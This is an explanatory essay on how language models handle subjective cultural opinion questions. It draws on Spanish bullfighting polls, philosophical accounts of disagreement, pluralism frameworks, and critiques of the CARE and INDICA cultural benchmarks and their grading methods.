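# Subjective cultural opinion questions and how language models should answer them

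## What a cultural opinion question is and why people disagree about the answer

A cultural opinion question is an open-ended question that asks for a subjective judgement or interpretation of a cultural entity, which is a dish, festival, garment, work, person or custom that exists in one culture or has a particular meaning there. One example is "Does rice with chorizo still count as paella?" The category comes from research on language models. *CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) used it to sort questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. People inside a culture often disagree about the answer. A model can give one view, set out several, report how opinion divides or offer its own verdict.

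Many other questions about a culture have answers that you can look up or observe. "Which region does paella come from?" is a question of fact, and the answer is Valencia. "Should a guest wait for the host before starting to eat?" is about a social norm, meaning what people expect of each other. "At what time do people in Spain have dinner?" is about an everyday practice that locals take for granted, and a survey of mealtimes would answer it. Norms and practices also vary by region and generation, but an answer that gives the usual pattern and its main exceptions leaves out little. By contrast, two Valencians may agree on the history of paella, what the cookbooks prescribe and what the restaurants serve, and still disagree about whether chorizo disqualifies the dish. As a rough test, a question is one of opinion if people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer.

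### Is bullfighting art?

The question "Is bullfighting art?", when someone asks it about Spain, can mean at least four things.

A person writing about heritage law wants a fact, and in law the answer is close to yes. Law 18/2013 protects bullfighting as part of Spain's cultural heritage, and its first article describes bullfighting as a body of artistic, creative and productive knowledge and activities. In October 2025 Congress refused to consider a citizens' bill to repeal the law, by 169 votes to 57 with 118 abstentions, according to *PSOE aligns with far-Right, leaves 'No Es Mi Cultura' ILP without debate* (2025) by AnimaNaturalis, an animal-rights group that backed the bill. The law was still in force a year later, when an animal-protection foundation was asking the parties in the general election to repeal it, according to Europa Press' *La Fundación Franz Weber pide a los partidos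 derogar la ley* (2026). Legal protection does not guarantee that bullfights take place. In a committee record from Congreso de los Diputados (2025), a supporter of repeal remarks that the Canary Islands no longer have bullfights and that Catalonia has had no formal ones since 2012. Bullfights did not return to Catalonia even after the Constitutional Court annulled its ban in 2016.

A journalist might use the same words to find out what Spaniards think. Pollsters have asked Spaniards whether they accept bullfights, identify with them and want the law to protect them, which are related to the question of whether bullfighting is art but different from it. The BBVA Foundation, which belongs to a Spanish bank, has people rate various uses of animals from 0 (unacceptable) to 10. Bullfights averaged 2.1 in its 2026 study, and seven in ten respondents rated them between 0 and 2, according to EcoAvant's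 *España acepta animales en ciencia y rechaza su uso en ocio* (2026). Medical research on animals averaged 6.5. A year earlier, bullfights averaged 1.8 in the foundation's telephone survey of 2,033 adults, according to Fundación BBVA's *La mayoría de los españoles percibe a los animales como seres cercanos* (2025). Scores for hunting, circuses and medical research also rose between the two studies, so the small increase is weak evidence that attitudes to bullfighting in particular changed. In 2025 opposition to using animals for entertainment was extreme on the left and in the centre, and milder on the right, among sympathisers of the conservative People's Party (PP) and of Vox, the party to its right.

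The polling firm Sigma Dos asked different questions when it surveyed 1,819 people for the newspaper *El Mundo* in April 2025. It found that 78% did not identify with bullfighting, according to AnimaNaturalis' *The 78% of the Spanish population rejects bullfighting* (2025). The figure was 82.1% among women and 73.6% among men. By party, it was 92.1% among voters of the left-wing alliance Sumar, 64.9% among PP voters and 60.1% among Vox voters. But only 48% of all respondents would end bullfighting's legal protection. That share was 58.9% among people aged 18 to 29 and 45.1% among those over 65. The headline's "rejects" is too strong, since a person can feel no attachment to a custom and still not want it to end. The custom is not dying out either. Spain held more than 21,000 bull events in 2025, according to Molina's *España es más taurina que nunca* (2026). They took place in 2,142 municipalities,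 about a quarter of Spain's total, and in 67% of municipalities in the Madrid region.

A third asker, perhaps a theatre student, wants an interpretation of what a bullfight is and what it means. The poet Federico García Lorca called it the most cultured festival in the world. Julian Pitt-Rivers, a British anthropologist who worked in Andalusia, read it as a ritual sacrifice. Others see a spectacle with a skilled performer and a paying crowd, closer to circus than to theatre. They are all describing the same event, with its costumes, cape work, fixed sequence of acts and death of the bull, but they disagree about which of these matters most. A survey could count how many people hold each reading, but it couldn't settle that disagreement. People can also defend bullfighting as culture without calling it art. Miguel Tellado of the PP defended it as "part of our culture, of our traditions" in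 Asharq Al-Awsat's *Spain Scraps National Bullfighting Prize Sparking Debate*, and the party praised it as an economic and cultural engine in the 2026 election campaign, according to El Plural's *El PP ensalza la bandera de la tauromaquia en campaña* (2026).

Whether bullfighting is good, or ought to continue, is a moral question. Ernest Urtasun, Spain's culture minister, abolished the national bullfighting prize in 2024 because in his view it rewarded "a form of animal abuse", according to Spain in English's *Spanish government scraps €30,000 national bullfighting prize, sparking debate*. The animal-rights party PACMA wants bullfighting abolished and, in Tercera Información's *PACMA apunta al desplome de la aceptación social de los toros* (2026), points to the gap between public opinion and public spending on bullfights. That is a reasonable argument about how a democracy should spend money,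 but it does not show that bullfighting is wrong, because a majority can be mistaken about the treatment of animals whether it supports a practice or opposes it. The Fundación del Toro de Lidia, which promotes bullfighting, replied to Urtasun that a culture minister must support every form of culture whatever his own preferences. This argument concerns a minister's duties and does not address the bull's suffering.

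In practice people conflate these questions. Aïda Gascón, the director of AnimaNaturalis, says that "torturing an animal is not art; it is violence", which answers the question about art on moral grounds. A heritage lawyer who says yes and a campaigner who says no may agree on every point of law and ethics. Someone can also believe, without contradiction, that bullfighting is an art and should stop. The wording of "Is bullfighting art?" doesn't show which question the asker means, but the rest of the conversation often does. A previous question about subsidies suggests the legal question, and one about Goya suggests the interpretive one. A model can settle the legal question by checking the statutes and find out what Spaniards think from a good survey, but the moral and interpretive questions require argument, so a poll can't answer the moral one.

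### Why the disagreement lasts

Even when the asker makes clear that the question is about interpretation, well-informed people will disagree. Philosophers' explanations for this disagreement lead to different conclusions about whether one answer can be better than another.

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume granted that beauty lies in the beholder's feeling, but he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense, delicacy, practice, wide experience comparing works and freedom from prejudice. He illustrated delicacy, the ability to notice what others miss, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Bystanders laugh at both until they empty the cask and find an old key on a leather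 thong.

On Hume's account, some answers about bullfighting are better than others, because a person who has watched many fights and also knows dance and theatre will notice things that a first-time visitor misses. Hume also accepted that some differences in taste come from temperament or from the customs of one's era and country, and that these need no correction. He required good judges to be both practised and free of prejudice. Such judges are hard to find for bullfighting, because most people who have sat through hundreds of fights like them, and so tend to be prejudiced in favour of bullfighting. Opponents can also draw on Hume's view that a work is worse as a work if it presents vicious conduct without disapproval. By that reasoning, cruelty could count against a bullfight as art.

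W. B. Gallie argued in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956) that the nature of certain concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, leads to endless disputes over their proper use, and that these disputes are no sign of confusion. Such concepts are evaluative, so calling something art credits it with an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can weigh differently, and its description stays open to revision as circumstances change. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, but they are still arguing about the same concept because they all accept an original example of it. In Spain's dispute over whether bullfighting is art, Goya's 1816 etchings of bullfights might serve as that example. Both sides accept the etchings as art but disagree about whether bullfighting itself is art. Defenders stress its form, skill and risk, while opponents answer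 that art can represent a death without causing one.

Gallie held that no general principle can decide between rival uses of a contested concept, but that arguments can still be stronger or weaker, and a person can have good reasons for changing sides. So one answer may be better supported than another without being the correct one. The account depends heavily on both sides sharing an exemplar. Without one, if one speaker uses "art" for any skilled performance and another only for work that deserves admiration, they have two concepts, and defining the word would end their disagreement.

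Max Kölbel's "Faultless Disagreement" (2004) goes further. Kölbel describes a case in which one thinker believes a proposition *p*, another believes not-*p*, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument appears to show that this is impossible:

1. Either *p* or not-*p* is true.
2. If *p* is true, the person who believes not-*p* believes something untrue. If not-*p* is true, the person who believes *p* does.
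3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. Therefore one of the two has made a mistake.

Kölbel's solution is to make truth relative to a perspective in matters that are not objective. A person then errs only by believing what is untrue in their own perspective. "Bullfighting is beautiful" can be true for an aficionado and false for the neighbour, and no neutral standpoint exists from which one answer is better. Each can still be wrong within their own perspective, for instance by generalising from one bad afternoon. Critics of this view ask what the two are disagreeing about if both are right. The view also fits the moral question poorly, since Gascón clearly thinks the defenders of bullfighting are at fault. It does not apply to factual questions, so anyone who believes that Spanish law gives bullfighting no protection is wrong.

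### Disagreement between cultures and within one

People can disagree between cultures, when those in one culture tend to answer differently from those in another, or within a culture, when its members give different answers. Both kinds of disagreement appear in CAS's *Opiniones de franceses, españoles y portugueses sobre la tauromaquia* (2024), a survey of 7,500 people in Spain, France and Portugal published by a campaign group. These are the three European countries that still have bullfights. French and Portuguese respondents agreed more often than Spaniards that bullfights should be banned, and women were more critical than men in every country. Comparing national averages would have shown only the difference between countries. Averages also hide how opinions vary within a country. If seven in ten Spaniards rate bullfights between 0 and 2 and the overall mean is 2.1, the other three in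 ten must average between 3 and 7.

For this reason "the Spanish view" of bullfighting may not exist. The 48% who favour ending its legal protection are not a majority. A large majority do not identify with bullfighting, but 31.3% of PP voters and 37.6% of Vox voters call themselves fans, and it would be strange to treat them as less Spanish for it. Parliament has kept a law that protects bullfighting as common heritage, though most people feel no tie to it. Spain's artists don't all share Lorca's enthusiasm either. El Plural's *Más de 25 rostros del mundo de la cultura piden por carta* (2026) reports that more than 25 figures from the arts and television wrote to the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, to ask for a vote on the future of bullfighting. It is also unclear where the culture begins and ends, since "Spain" includes both Seville and Barcelona but leaves out the aficionados of Nîmes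 and Mexico City.

Spaniards do largely agree on some questions. In the BBVA Foundation's 2026 study, 95% considered the abandonment of pets a serious or very serious problem, and it would be fair to report that as the common view. Finding out whether a culture has a common view requires checking each question separately.

### Three kinds of pluralism

If people in a culture hold several views, a model can represent those views in more than one way. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for building AI systems that serve people with different values, defines three.

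Overton pluralism means answering a question with the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*, a model *M* is Overton-pluralistic when *M(x) = W(x)*. Asked about bullfighting, such a model might answer: "Some Spaniards see bullfighting as an art, some see it as a ritual or a popular show, and many see it as cruelty that the bullfighter's skill doesn't excuse."

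Steerable pluralism means that a model answers from a particular perspective when asked to. The model receives the question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a philosophy or a group of people, and its answer must faithfully reflect *a*. A user who asks for a bullfighting fan's view might get the answer "Yes, because the matador gives shape to a real danger, and no two fights are alike."

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population gives it. A single reply might be just "No, I don't see it as art", but over many runs a pluralistic model says this as often as Spaniards would, so one reply isn't enough to check for the property. An answer that quotes the 78% from the Sigma Dos poll reports a distribution instead of sampling from it. This is closer to an Overton answer that states how much support each view has, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest as a remedy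 for false balance.

The main dangers of Overton pluralism are false balance and the problem of who decides which views are reasonable. A follower of Hume would include the views of qualified critics, however few, whereas someone going by headcount would include any view that many people hold. Gallie's account fits the Overton format well, provided that the answer includes the arguments as well as the positions. On Kölbel's account, a verdict of taste is true only from some perspective, which points towards steerable pluralism, since the user may as well know which perspective the answer takes. But steering has its own risk. Aficionados, for example, disagree with each other, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by too broad an attribute can stereotype or "flatten" people.

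Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey or try out a questionnaire. It is less suitable for a person who asks only once, because they will sometimes get a minority opinion without being told it is one. It also requires choosing a population and having data on what that population thinks. Sorensen and colleagues note that such data may not exist for many open-ended questions. For example, surveys of how acceptable people find bullfighting, or how many identify with it, do not measure the share of Spaniards who consider it art.

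### How researchers grade and train answers

A reference answer is a human-written answer that researchers use to score a model's answer. They often use a language model, called a judge model, to do the scoring. This works well for a question such as where paella comes from. But if the reference answer to the bullfighting question is yes, a judge model that follows it closely may mark down a well-argued no.

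Preference tuning trains a model further on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other, so that it becomes more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Sorensen and colleagues object that the usual methods fit the model to an average preference and treat differences between people as noise.

Inter-annotator agreement is a statistic for how closely several human raters give the same ratings. One common version is Krippendorff's alpha,

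α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement that the raters show and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Identical ratings give 1, and ratings no closer than chance give 0. The statistic covers only the people who did the rating. Two aficionados from Seville could reach an alpha near 1 on a set of answers about bullfighting, and two campaigners from Barcelona could do the same with the opposite scores.

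## CARE: a dataset that answers opinion questions with a culture's common view

CARE combines reference answers, preference tuning and ratings by native speakers. Guo and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Sony collected 3,490 questions about culture, mainly Chinese, Arab and Japanese, and about 31,700 rated answers. Training on native speakers' preferences made models better at questions about a culture, and a modest amount of this data helped more than a larger amount of general preference data. That finding covers cultural questions as a whole, and opinion questions are a small part of the dataset. The method suits them less well than it suits questions of fact.

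The questions fall into five categories: cultural entities, opinions, social norms, commonsense and literacy. CARE has 136 opinion questions about Chinese culture, 104 about Arab culture and 100 about Japanese culture, which together make up just under a tenth of the dataset. The test set includes 30 from each culture, so at most 250 remain for training. The 30 Arab test questions have to represent the views of people from Morocco to Oman.

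### Confucius and stinky tofu

CARE's guideline illustrates its opinion category with a question about Confucius. Chinese opinion of Confucius has swung widely over the past century. Reformers in the 1910s and 1920s blamed Confucian teaching for China's weakness, and the Communist Party campaigned against him in the early 1970s. Thirty years later the government named its language institutes abroad after him.

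Someone who asks about Confucius may want to know how Chinese people regard him, what he meant or whether his teaching is any good. As with bullfighting, a survey could settle only the first question. CARE's definition covers both judgement and interpretation, but its method treats every question as a request for the common view. If a reference answer called Confucius a great teacher whom Chinese people revere, a user who asked whether his teaching was good would learn only that he is popular.

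A reference answer of this kind is an estimate, even as a report of what people think. One person may correctly describe what Chinese people generally think of Confucius, but checking that description would take a survey.

Stinky tofu is strong-smelling fermented bean curd, and people who grew up with it disagree about whether it tastes good. Guo and colleagues recommend answering questions about it neutrally. Such an answer might be: "Many people love stinky tofu for its strong flavour, while others can't get past the smell." This is a small example of Overton pluralism. The advice is good because fans and critics of the dish could both accept the answer as true, and a tourist would learn what to expect.

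The sentence still leaves out how many people are on each side and whether the split follows region or age. A user who asked "Should I try it?" may also want a recommendation, and a model could add one, such as trying a small fried portion first, without misrepresenting anybody. "Neutral" is also an ambiguous instruction, because "Stinky tofu is a traditional fermented snack" is neutral but contains no opinions. A model that learned neutrality from answers like that would avoid opinion questions.

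The example does show that one reference answer can reflect disagreement. Sometimes the common view in a culture is that people differ, and a reference answer can include that if its writer chooses to.

### Why CARE leaves out the niqab

Guo and colleagues kept to topics on which people in a culture broadly agree, because these allow comparisons that other researchers can repeat. They excluded contested topics such as the niqab, a veil that some Muslim women wear over the face, leaving the eyes uncovered. If raters disagree about the right answer, a model's score depends on which raters the laboratory hired, and a second laboratory with different raters might rank the same models in a different order.

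That is a sound reason for someone building a benchmark, but the stinky tofu example weakens it. People disagree about the dish, and a neutral answer still gives the grader something stable to compare with. A neutral answer about the niqab could do the same.

People disagree about which wording on the niqab is neutral. "Wearing the niqab is a personal choice" may sound neutral to a reader in London, but it contradicts Muslims who hold that Islam requires the veil, and also critics who think that many women who wear it have no real choice. Fans and critics of stinky tofu can agree on how to describe their difference. A reference answer about the niqab could still set out each position in terms that its holders accept, and people from the different camps could check it. Raters would then have to judge whether an answer represents the positions fairly, whichever they hold themselves. This would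 cost more and might produce noisier scores. Leaving out the niqab was therefore a convenient way to keep comparisons repeatable, but a repeatable test of such questions may still be possible.

Because of this exclusion, a high opinion score on CARE means that a model does well on opinions that are mostly uncontroversial within the culture. The score is weak evidence about how the model would handle a question about the veil. The dataset also can't show that Chinese, Arab or Japanese people usually share a view, because its builders chose questions on which they do.

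### From ratings to training pairs

Native speakers rated nine models' answers to each question. The best-rated and worst-rated answers became a training pair for preference tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded answers to the test questions against the reference answers to measure the effect of the tuning.

If nine answers about stinky tofu include a neutral, well-informed one, an equally well-informed recommendation, and one that confuses the dish with a kind of cheese, the training pair will contrast one of the two good answers with the mistaken one. The method omits the comparison between the two good answers, which would teach the model how to treat a difference of taste. Such pairs mainly teach a model to avoid gross mistakes, which has little to do with disagreement. That is still worth learning, and it is probably most of what a small model needs when it knows little about the culture.

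The raters could also choose only among the answers they received. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), a study with 15,000 people from five countries, found that people's preferences vary substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models, and that existing ways of collecting preference data fail to capture that diversity. If all nine models gave roughly the same verdict on Confucius, a rater who disagreed would have had no answer to rate highly.

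### The scores before and after tuning

On the Chinese opinion questions, Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 4.16 to 5.90 out of 10 after tuning. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 7.86 to 8.76. Both models date from 2024, so these results can't be assumed to apply to current ones.

Even after tuning, Llama scored almost two points below the untuned Qwen. Guo and colleagues link such gaps to developers' uneven access to culturally relevant data across regions. They also conclude that models that start stronger gain more from tuning, but here that depends on how the gain is measured. Llama gained more points (1.74, against 0.90 for Qwen), while Qwen closed more of its distance to a perfect score (42%, against 30% for Llama).

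Thirty questions is also a small sample. Qwen's gain totals 27 points across all its answers, which could come from just three answers rising from 1 to 10. Llama's gain would take about six such answers, so luck on a few questions is less likely to explain it.

A higher score means that GPT-4o judged the tuned model's answers to fit the reference answers better. The model may have stopped making factual errors about the entity, learned which view is common, or picked up the length and tone that GPT-4o scores highly. An average score can't separate these explanations. Most of CARE's questions concern categories other than opinions, so better knowledge of dishes, customs and people may well account for much of the improvement on opinion questions.

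### What the raters agreed on

Guo and colleagues report high agreement between raters on opinion questions, with Spearman correlations of 0.88 to 0.90. Spearman's correlation compares the order in which two people rank the same items. For *n* items without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of an item. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

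The instructions told raters to rely on the reference answer, which changes what the correlation of 0.9 measures. Without that instruction, it could suggest that native speakers largely share the opinions in question. Two imaginary raters, one who loves stinky tofu and one who hates it, can illustrate the difference. Each ranks five answers, first by their own taste and then by closeness to a neutral reference answer.

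| Answer | Lover, own taste | Hater, own taste | Lover, with reference | Hater, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's delicious | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mostly praise | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Some love it, others hate it | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly criticism | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| It's disgusting | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The two raters rank the answers in opposite orders when they go by their own taste. The squared rank differences add up to 40, and ρ is −1. When they are given the reference answer, both rank the balanced answer first and the extreme ones last, and they use their own taste only to order answers that are equally far from the reference. The squared differences then add up to 4, and ρ is 0.8, even though neither rater's opinion of tofu has changed.

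The same thing would happen if the reference answer said that stinky tofu is delicious. A conscientious rater who hates it would still mark down "it's disgusting" because it departs from the reference. CARE's high correlations therefore show that raters can agree on how well an answer fits a given text, which is useful because ratings that varied at random would make poor training data. But we can infer little from them about whether the raters would have written that text themselves.

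Differences in answer quality may also raise the correlation. Some of the nine models probably gave wrong, vague or badly written answers, which two people with opposite opinions of Confucius would both rank at the bottom. To measure shared opinion, researchers would have to remove the reference answer and compare competent answers that differ only in the view they take.

### What the grading prompt asks for

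The prompt for GPT-4o lists accuracy, depth and relevance as criteria to consider, but not whether the answer represents disagreement. The listed criteria are enough for a question about when a festival takes place, but none of them was designed to assess how an answer to an opinion question handles disagreement.

Accuracy is the hardest criterion to apply. "Confucius is China's greatest thinker" isn't accurate or inaccurate in the way a date is, and a judge model that checks it against the reference answer may mark down a view that many Chinese people hold. Depth could favour an answer with several views because it has more in it, but it favours a long essay supporting a single view just as much. Relevance might count against a minority view if the reference answer doesn't mention it.

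Suppose one model writes three careful paragraphs on why Confucius deserves admiration. A second model writes that most Chinese people admire him but some blame him for a culture of deference, and explains both views. The second model should score higher if the reference answer mentions both attitudes, but the first may win if it mentions only admiration, and nothing in the prompt would prevent that. Whoever wrote each reference answer therefore decided how to represent disagreement on that question.

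The judge model is also biased. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* reports that reward models, which score answers during training, rely mostly on surface features when they assess cultural answers. A prompt that asked about disagreement wouldn't fix that, but it would at least direct the judge to look for the views an answer leaves out, which is what measures of coverage count.

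### *Laowai*: a usage that some people dispute

One example in CARE's guideline concerns *laowai*, an informal Chinese word for a foreigner. CARE gives a single answer about how people use the word, although both its meaning and tone are disputed. Researchers have surveyed native speakers and interviewed foreigners about the word, so readers can check what a single answer leaves out.

Most Chinese speakers consider the word *laowai* harmless. Mao (2015), in *Who is a Laowai?*, had 290 native Chinese respondents rate it on a five-point scale from derogatory to complimentary. Of these, 253 chose the neutral midpoint, 25 a complimentary point and 12 a derogatory one. They seem to have chosen the midpoint because they considered the word neutral, not because it was the easy choice. When they rated the typical *laowai* on five other scales, such as cautious to adventurous, only 44 to 101 of them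 chose the midpoint on each scale.

The sample was geographically limited, with about 80% of respondents living in Jiangsu, a prosperous coastal province, and the rest in Beijing, Shanghai or Shandong. Mao also cites an earlier study that concluded, from the opinions of Chinese and foreign university students, that *laowai* is slightly derogatory. Even if few native speakers share the objection to the word, it has had some effect inside China. Some businesses in Beijing have had to avoid *laowai* after complaints, and some Chinese sales staff have lost pay for using it.

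Native speakers also differ about whom the word covers. A dictionary will define *laowai* as "foreigner", but while 65.9% of Mao's respondents would call an American a *laowai*, at most 17.8% would use the word for someone from Japan, Korea, India, Singapore or Vietnam. For Brazilians, Kenyans, Congolese and Saudis, the share was around 40%. When Mao showed photographs of foreigners without giving their nationality, over 90% of respondents applied the word to the white faces and fewer than 8% applied it to the East Asian ones. Of 11 people Mao interviewed beforehand, nine thought *laowai* mainly meant white Westerners and two thought it meant all non-Chinese. A model that answers "it means foreigner" misses how most of these people use the word.

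People called *laowai* often hear the word differently. Yang Liu and Charles Self interviewed 35 Americans living in mainland China and reported the results in *American expatriates discomfort at becoming the other in mainland China*, published in Identities. Interviewees who were called *laowai* felt that it marked them as permanent outsiders. One recalled being told "You don't understand it because you are laowai." Liu and Self attribute the discomfort more to how people use the word than to the word itself. That fits with Mao's survey, which asked about the word in isolation, because a word can be neutral on a questionnaire and still hurt when someone uses it to dismiss a person's Chinese.

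Foreigners also disagree about whether *laowai* is offensive. Stenberg writes that only a minority of Westerners find it offensive, and that many call themselves *laowai*, often with some irony. In *Laowai not a racist term, but people's trust in peril*, the journalist Lin (2022) reports that most Chinese people mean no offence by the word, but that an American colleague disliked it. The colleague took *wai* to mean "outside", whereas Lin explains it as short for *waiguoren*, the ordinary word for a foreigner.

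The disagreement about whom *laowai* covers is clearly within the culture. Whether the word offends mainly divides Chinese speakers from foreigners, and CARE's raters are native speakers, so its method captures only one side. Whether foreigners' views matter depends on the question. Asking native speakers is the right way to find out what Chinese people mean by *laowai*, and "usually nothing bad" is a well-supported answer. But a Chinese student who wants to know whether to call a classmate *laowai* also needs to know how foreign classmates feel about the word. An American who has lived in Shanghai for ten years might also object to being left out of a discussion of how people in China use a word for Americans.

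A short answer could reflect this evidence fairly by saying that most Chinese speakers use *laowai* neutrally, mainly for white foreigners, and that some foreigners dislike it because it marks them as outsiders. If the reference answer gave only the first point, a judge model might treat the second as a digression or an error, though a user about to speak to a foreign colleague would probably find it the most useful part.

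### The objection from internal diversity

In *Culture is Everywhere* (2025), Oh, Cha and colleagues criticise the common ways of testing models on culture, and much of their criticism applies to how CARE treats opinion questions. They argue that no single viewpoint can represent a culture without leaving out much of its diversity. Their example is gun control, which ChatGPT has tended to frame in terms of individual liberty, a predominantly American view. Yet many Americans put public safety first, so an evaluation that treated the liberty frame as the American answer would mark down their views.

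They also criticise measures that compare an answer with one reference text. These measures penalise variation that people in the culture would accept, and they can miss patterns that appear only across many answers. When asked about West Java in Indonesia, models repeatedly mentioned the local dish *seblak*. Each answer may be right on its own, but together they reduce the region's food to one dish. CARE's grading can miss such patterns too, because GPT-4o scores one answer at a time. A model could describe every Chinese thinker and custom in the same reverent tone and still score well on each question.

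Oh and colleagues think judge models are promising for questions with no single correct answer, but they warn that a judge model's own cultural perspective can influence its judgments. The evaluation can then become circular, with one model rating another highly because both share the same perspective. They would prefer to test whether a model can understand and express the range of views within a society, though they concede that this would be expensive.

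Neither paper cites the other, but Guo and colleagues' case for consensus topics works as a reply to the objection. If a benchmark includes only questions on which people in a culture broadly agree, a single reference answer leaves out few people's views, and different laboratories can get the same results when they compare models. The objection applies most strongly to items the filter failed to remove, such as *laowai*.

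The reply works better for some questions than for others. Nearly all Spaniards consider the abandonment of pets a serious problem, so a reference answer that said this would leave out hardly anyone. A single answer on gun control in the United States would leave out tens of millions of people. Oh and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, so they don't show how much diversity a typical reference answer loses. CARE conflicts with their demands mainly over grading. It meets some of the others by relying on native speakers and using free-form answers. Many tests of cultural values instead use multiple-choice questionnaires, which Oh and colleagues consider noisy and easily swayed by small changes in wording.

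But the reply assumes that the builders of a dataset can tell which topics have a consensus. CARE's agreement figures can't confirm that they chose correctly, because the raters worked from the reference answers. Researchers could check this directly and fairly easily by giving the 340 opinion questions to a varied group of native speakers, without the reference answers, and counting the different views they give. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, the common view is a fair standard for grading a model. Otherwise, the reference answer should report the split, as Guo and colleagues recommend for stinky tofu.

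## Does a culture have one answer? Measurements in India and in the World Values Survey

CARE's method depends on knowing in advance which questions have a common answer within a culture. Other researchers have measured how much people from the same country agree, using questions about Indian customs, dilemmas of etiquette and the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. They found that people in a country share an answer to some questions but not others, even among questions chosen because people were likely to agree.

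### Customs in five regions of India

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested whether everyday customs are the same across India. They split the country into North, South, East, West and Central regions and recruited five people from each, all of whom had lived in their region for more than half their lives. All 25 answered the same 611 questions in their own words, covering eight areas of life, including greetings, food, weddings and traffic.

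The researchers recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of its five participants gave answers with the same meaning, and otherwise entered "N/A". They dropped 96 questions on which no region reached this threshold. The remaining 515 questions, with 1,630 regional answers, make up a benchmark called INDICA.

All five regions had an answer to 132 of the 515 questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of these, or 39.4%. The paper's abstract presents 39.4% as the share of all questions on which the regions agree, but 52 is only about 10% of 515. The higher figure shows how often the regions agree when each has an answer of its own. The lower one shows how often INDICA contains an answer that holds for the whole country. The paper's figures for each area of life use all the questions in that area:

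| Area of life | Questions | Same answer in all five regions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 (22.6%) |
| Education | 58 | 8 (13.8%) |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 (13.6%) |
| Communication | 47 | 6 (12.8%) |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 (10.5%) |
| Finance | 53 | 4 (7.5%) |
| Food | 50 | 3 (6.0%) |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 (1.8%) |

Traffic probably comes first because many of its rules are national. For example, participants in every region said tinted car windows are not allowed. Festivals come last because regions celebrate different ones, or celebrate the same season differently. When asked about games at the harvest festival, people in the South named *jallikattu*, in which men try to hold on to a running bull, and people in Central India named kite flying.

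Some of the disagreement comes from a strict matching rule. If the auspicious fabric for celebrations was silk in one region and silk and cotton in another, the researchers counted the answers as different. They also counted the answers as different when the usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the North and bangles in the South, although bangles are a kind of jewellery.

The choice of judge also affects how much agreement a study finds. GPT-4o first compared the regions' answers, and the researchers then checked every comparison. They overruled GPT-4o on 636 (28.9%) of the comparisons between two regions. In 634 of these, GPT-4o had found agreement and the researchers found none. A study that relied on GPT-4o alone would have made India look much more uniform.

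Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mainly regional. That conclusion is a little strong, because it relies on unanimity among five regions, which is a demanding test. When two regions both had an answer, their rate of agreement ranged from 60.1% for the South and East to 68.3% for the North and Central India.

### What "N/A" leaves out

The regional answers also hide disagreement within each region. With 611 questions and five regions, INDICA could have had 3,055 regional answers, but it has 1,630. In the other 47% of cases, fewer than four of the five people from a region gave matching answers. This may be the study's most important result on whether a culture has one answer, but the regional answer in these cases is just "N/A". A region that split three to two between two customs gets the same label as one where five people gave five different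 answers. The tests of language models skip these cases, although they are the ones in which a model would have to deal with disagreement.

Five people are also a small sample. Suppose that 80% of people in every region follow the same custom. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people in one region name it is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74.

The chance that this happens in all five regions is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. A custom that four in five Indians follow would therefore usually fail to appear as a national one, making India look more divided than it is. Small samples can also hide real division. If a region is evenly split between two customs, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four of its five participants follow the same one, which would look like a regional answer.

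The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, so most were probably comfortable with English and the internet. Madhusudan and colleagues did not break the answers down by religion, caste, gender or whether people lived in a city, which may matter more than region on some subjects. Hindu, Jain and Muslim neighbours, for instance, might disagree about which meat is traditional.

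INDICA's questions concern practices, and the instructions for writing them excluded preferences. Opinions might vary more than practices. Drivers have to agree on which side of the road to use, and wedding guests usually follow the local dress code, but neighbours don't need to agree on what is beautiful or cruel. South Indians can all name *jallikattu* as their harvest sport and still disagree about whether it harms the bulls. On other subjects, opinions might vary less than practices, since people who celebrate different festivals may all think that festivals bring families together. We would need a survey of opinions to know how the two compare.

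### How models answered the Indian questions

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, most of them released in 2025. In one test, they named the region in the question, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?", and asked for a one-sentence answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers against those of the participants. Depending on the model, it marked 13.4% to 20.9% of answers as fully correct, 61.3% to 75.3% as partly correct, and 10.6% to 17.8% as wrong.

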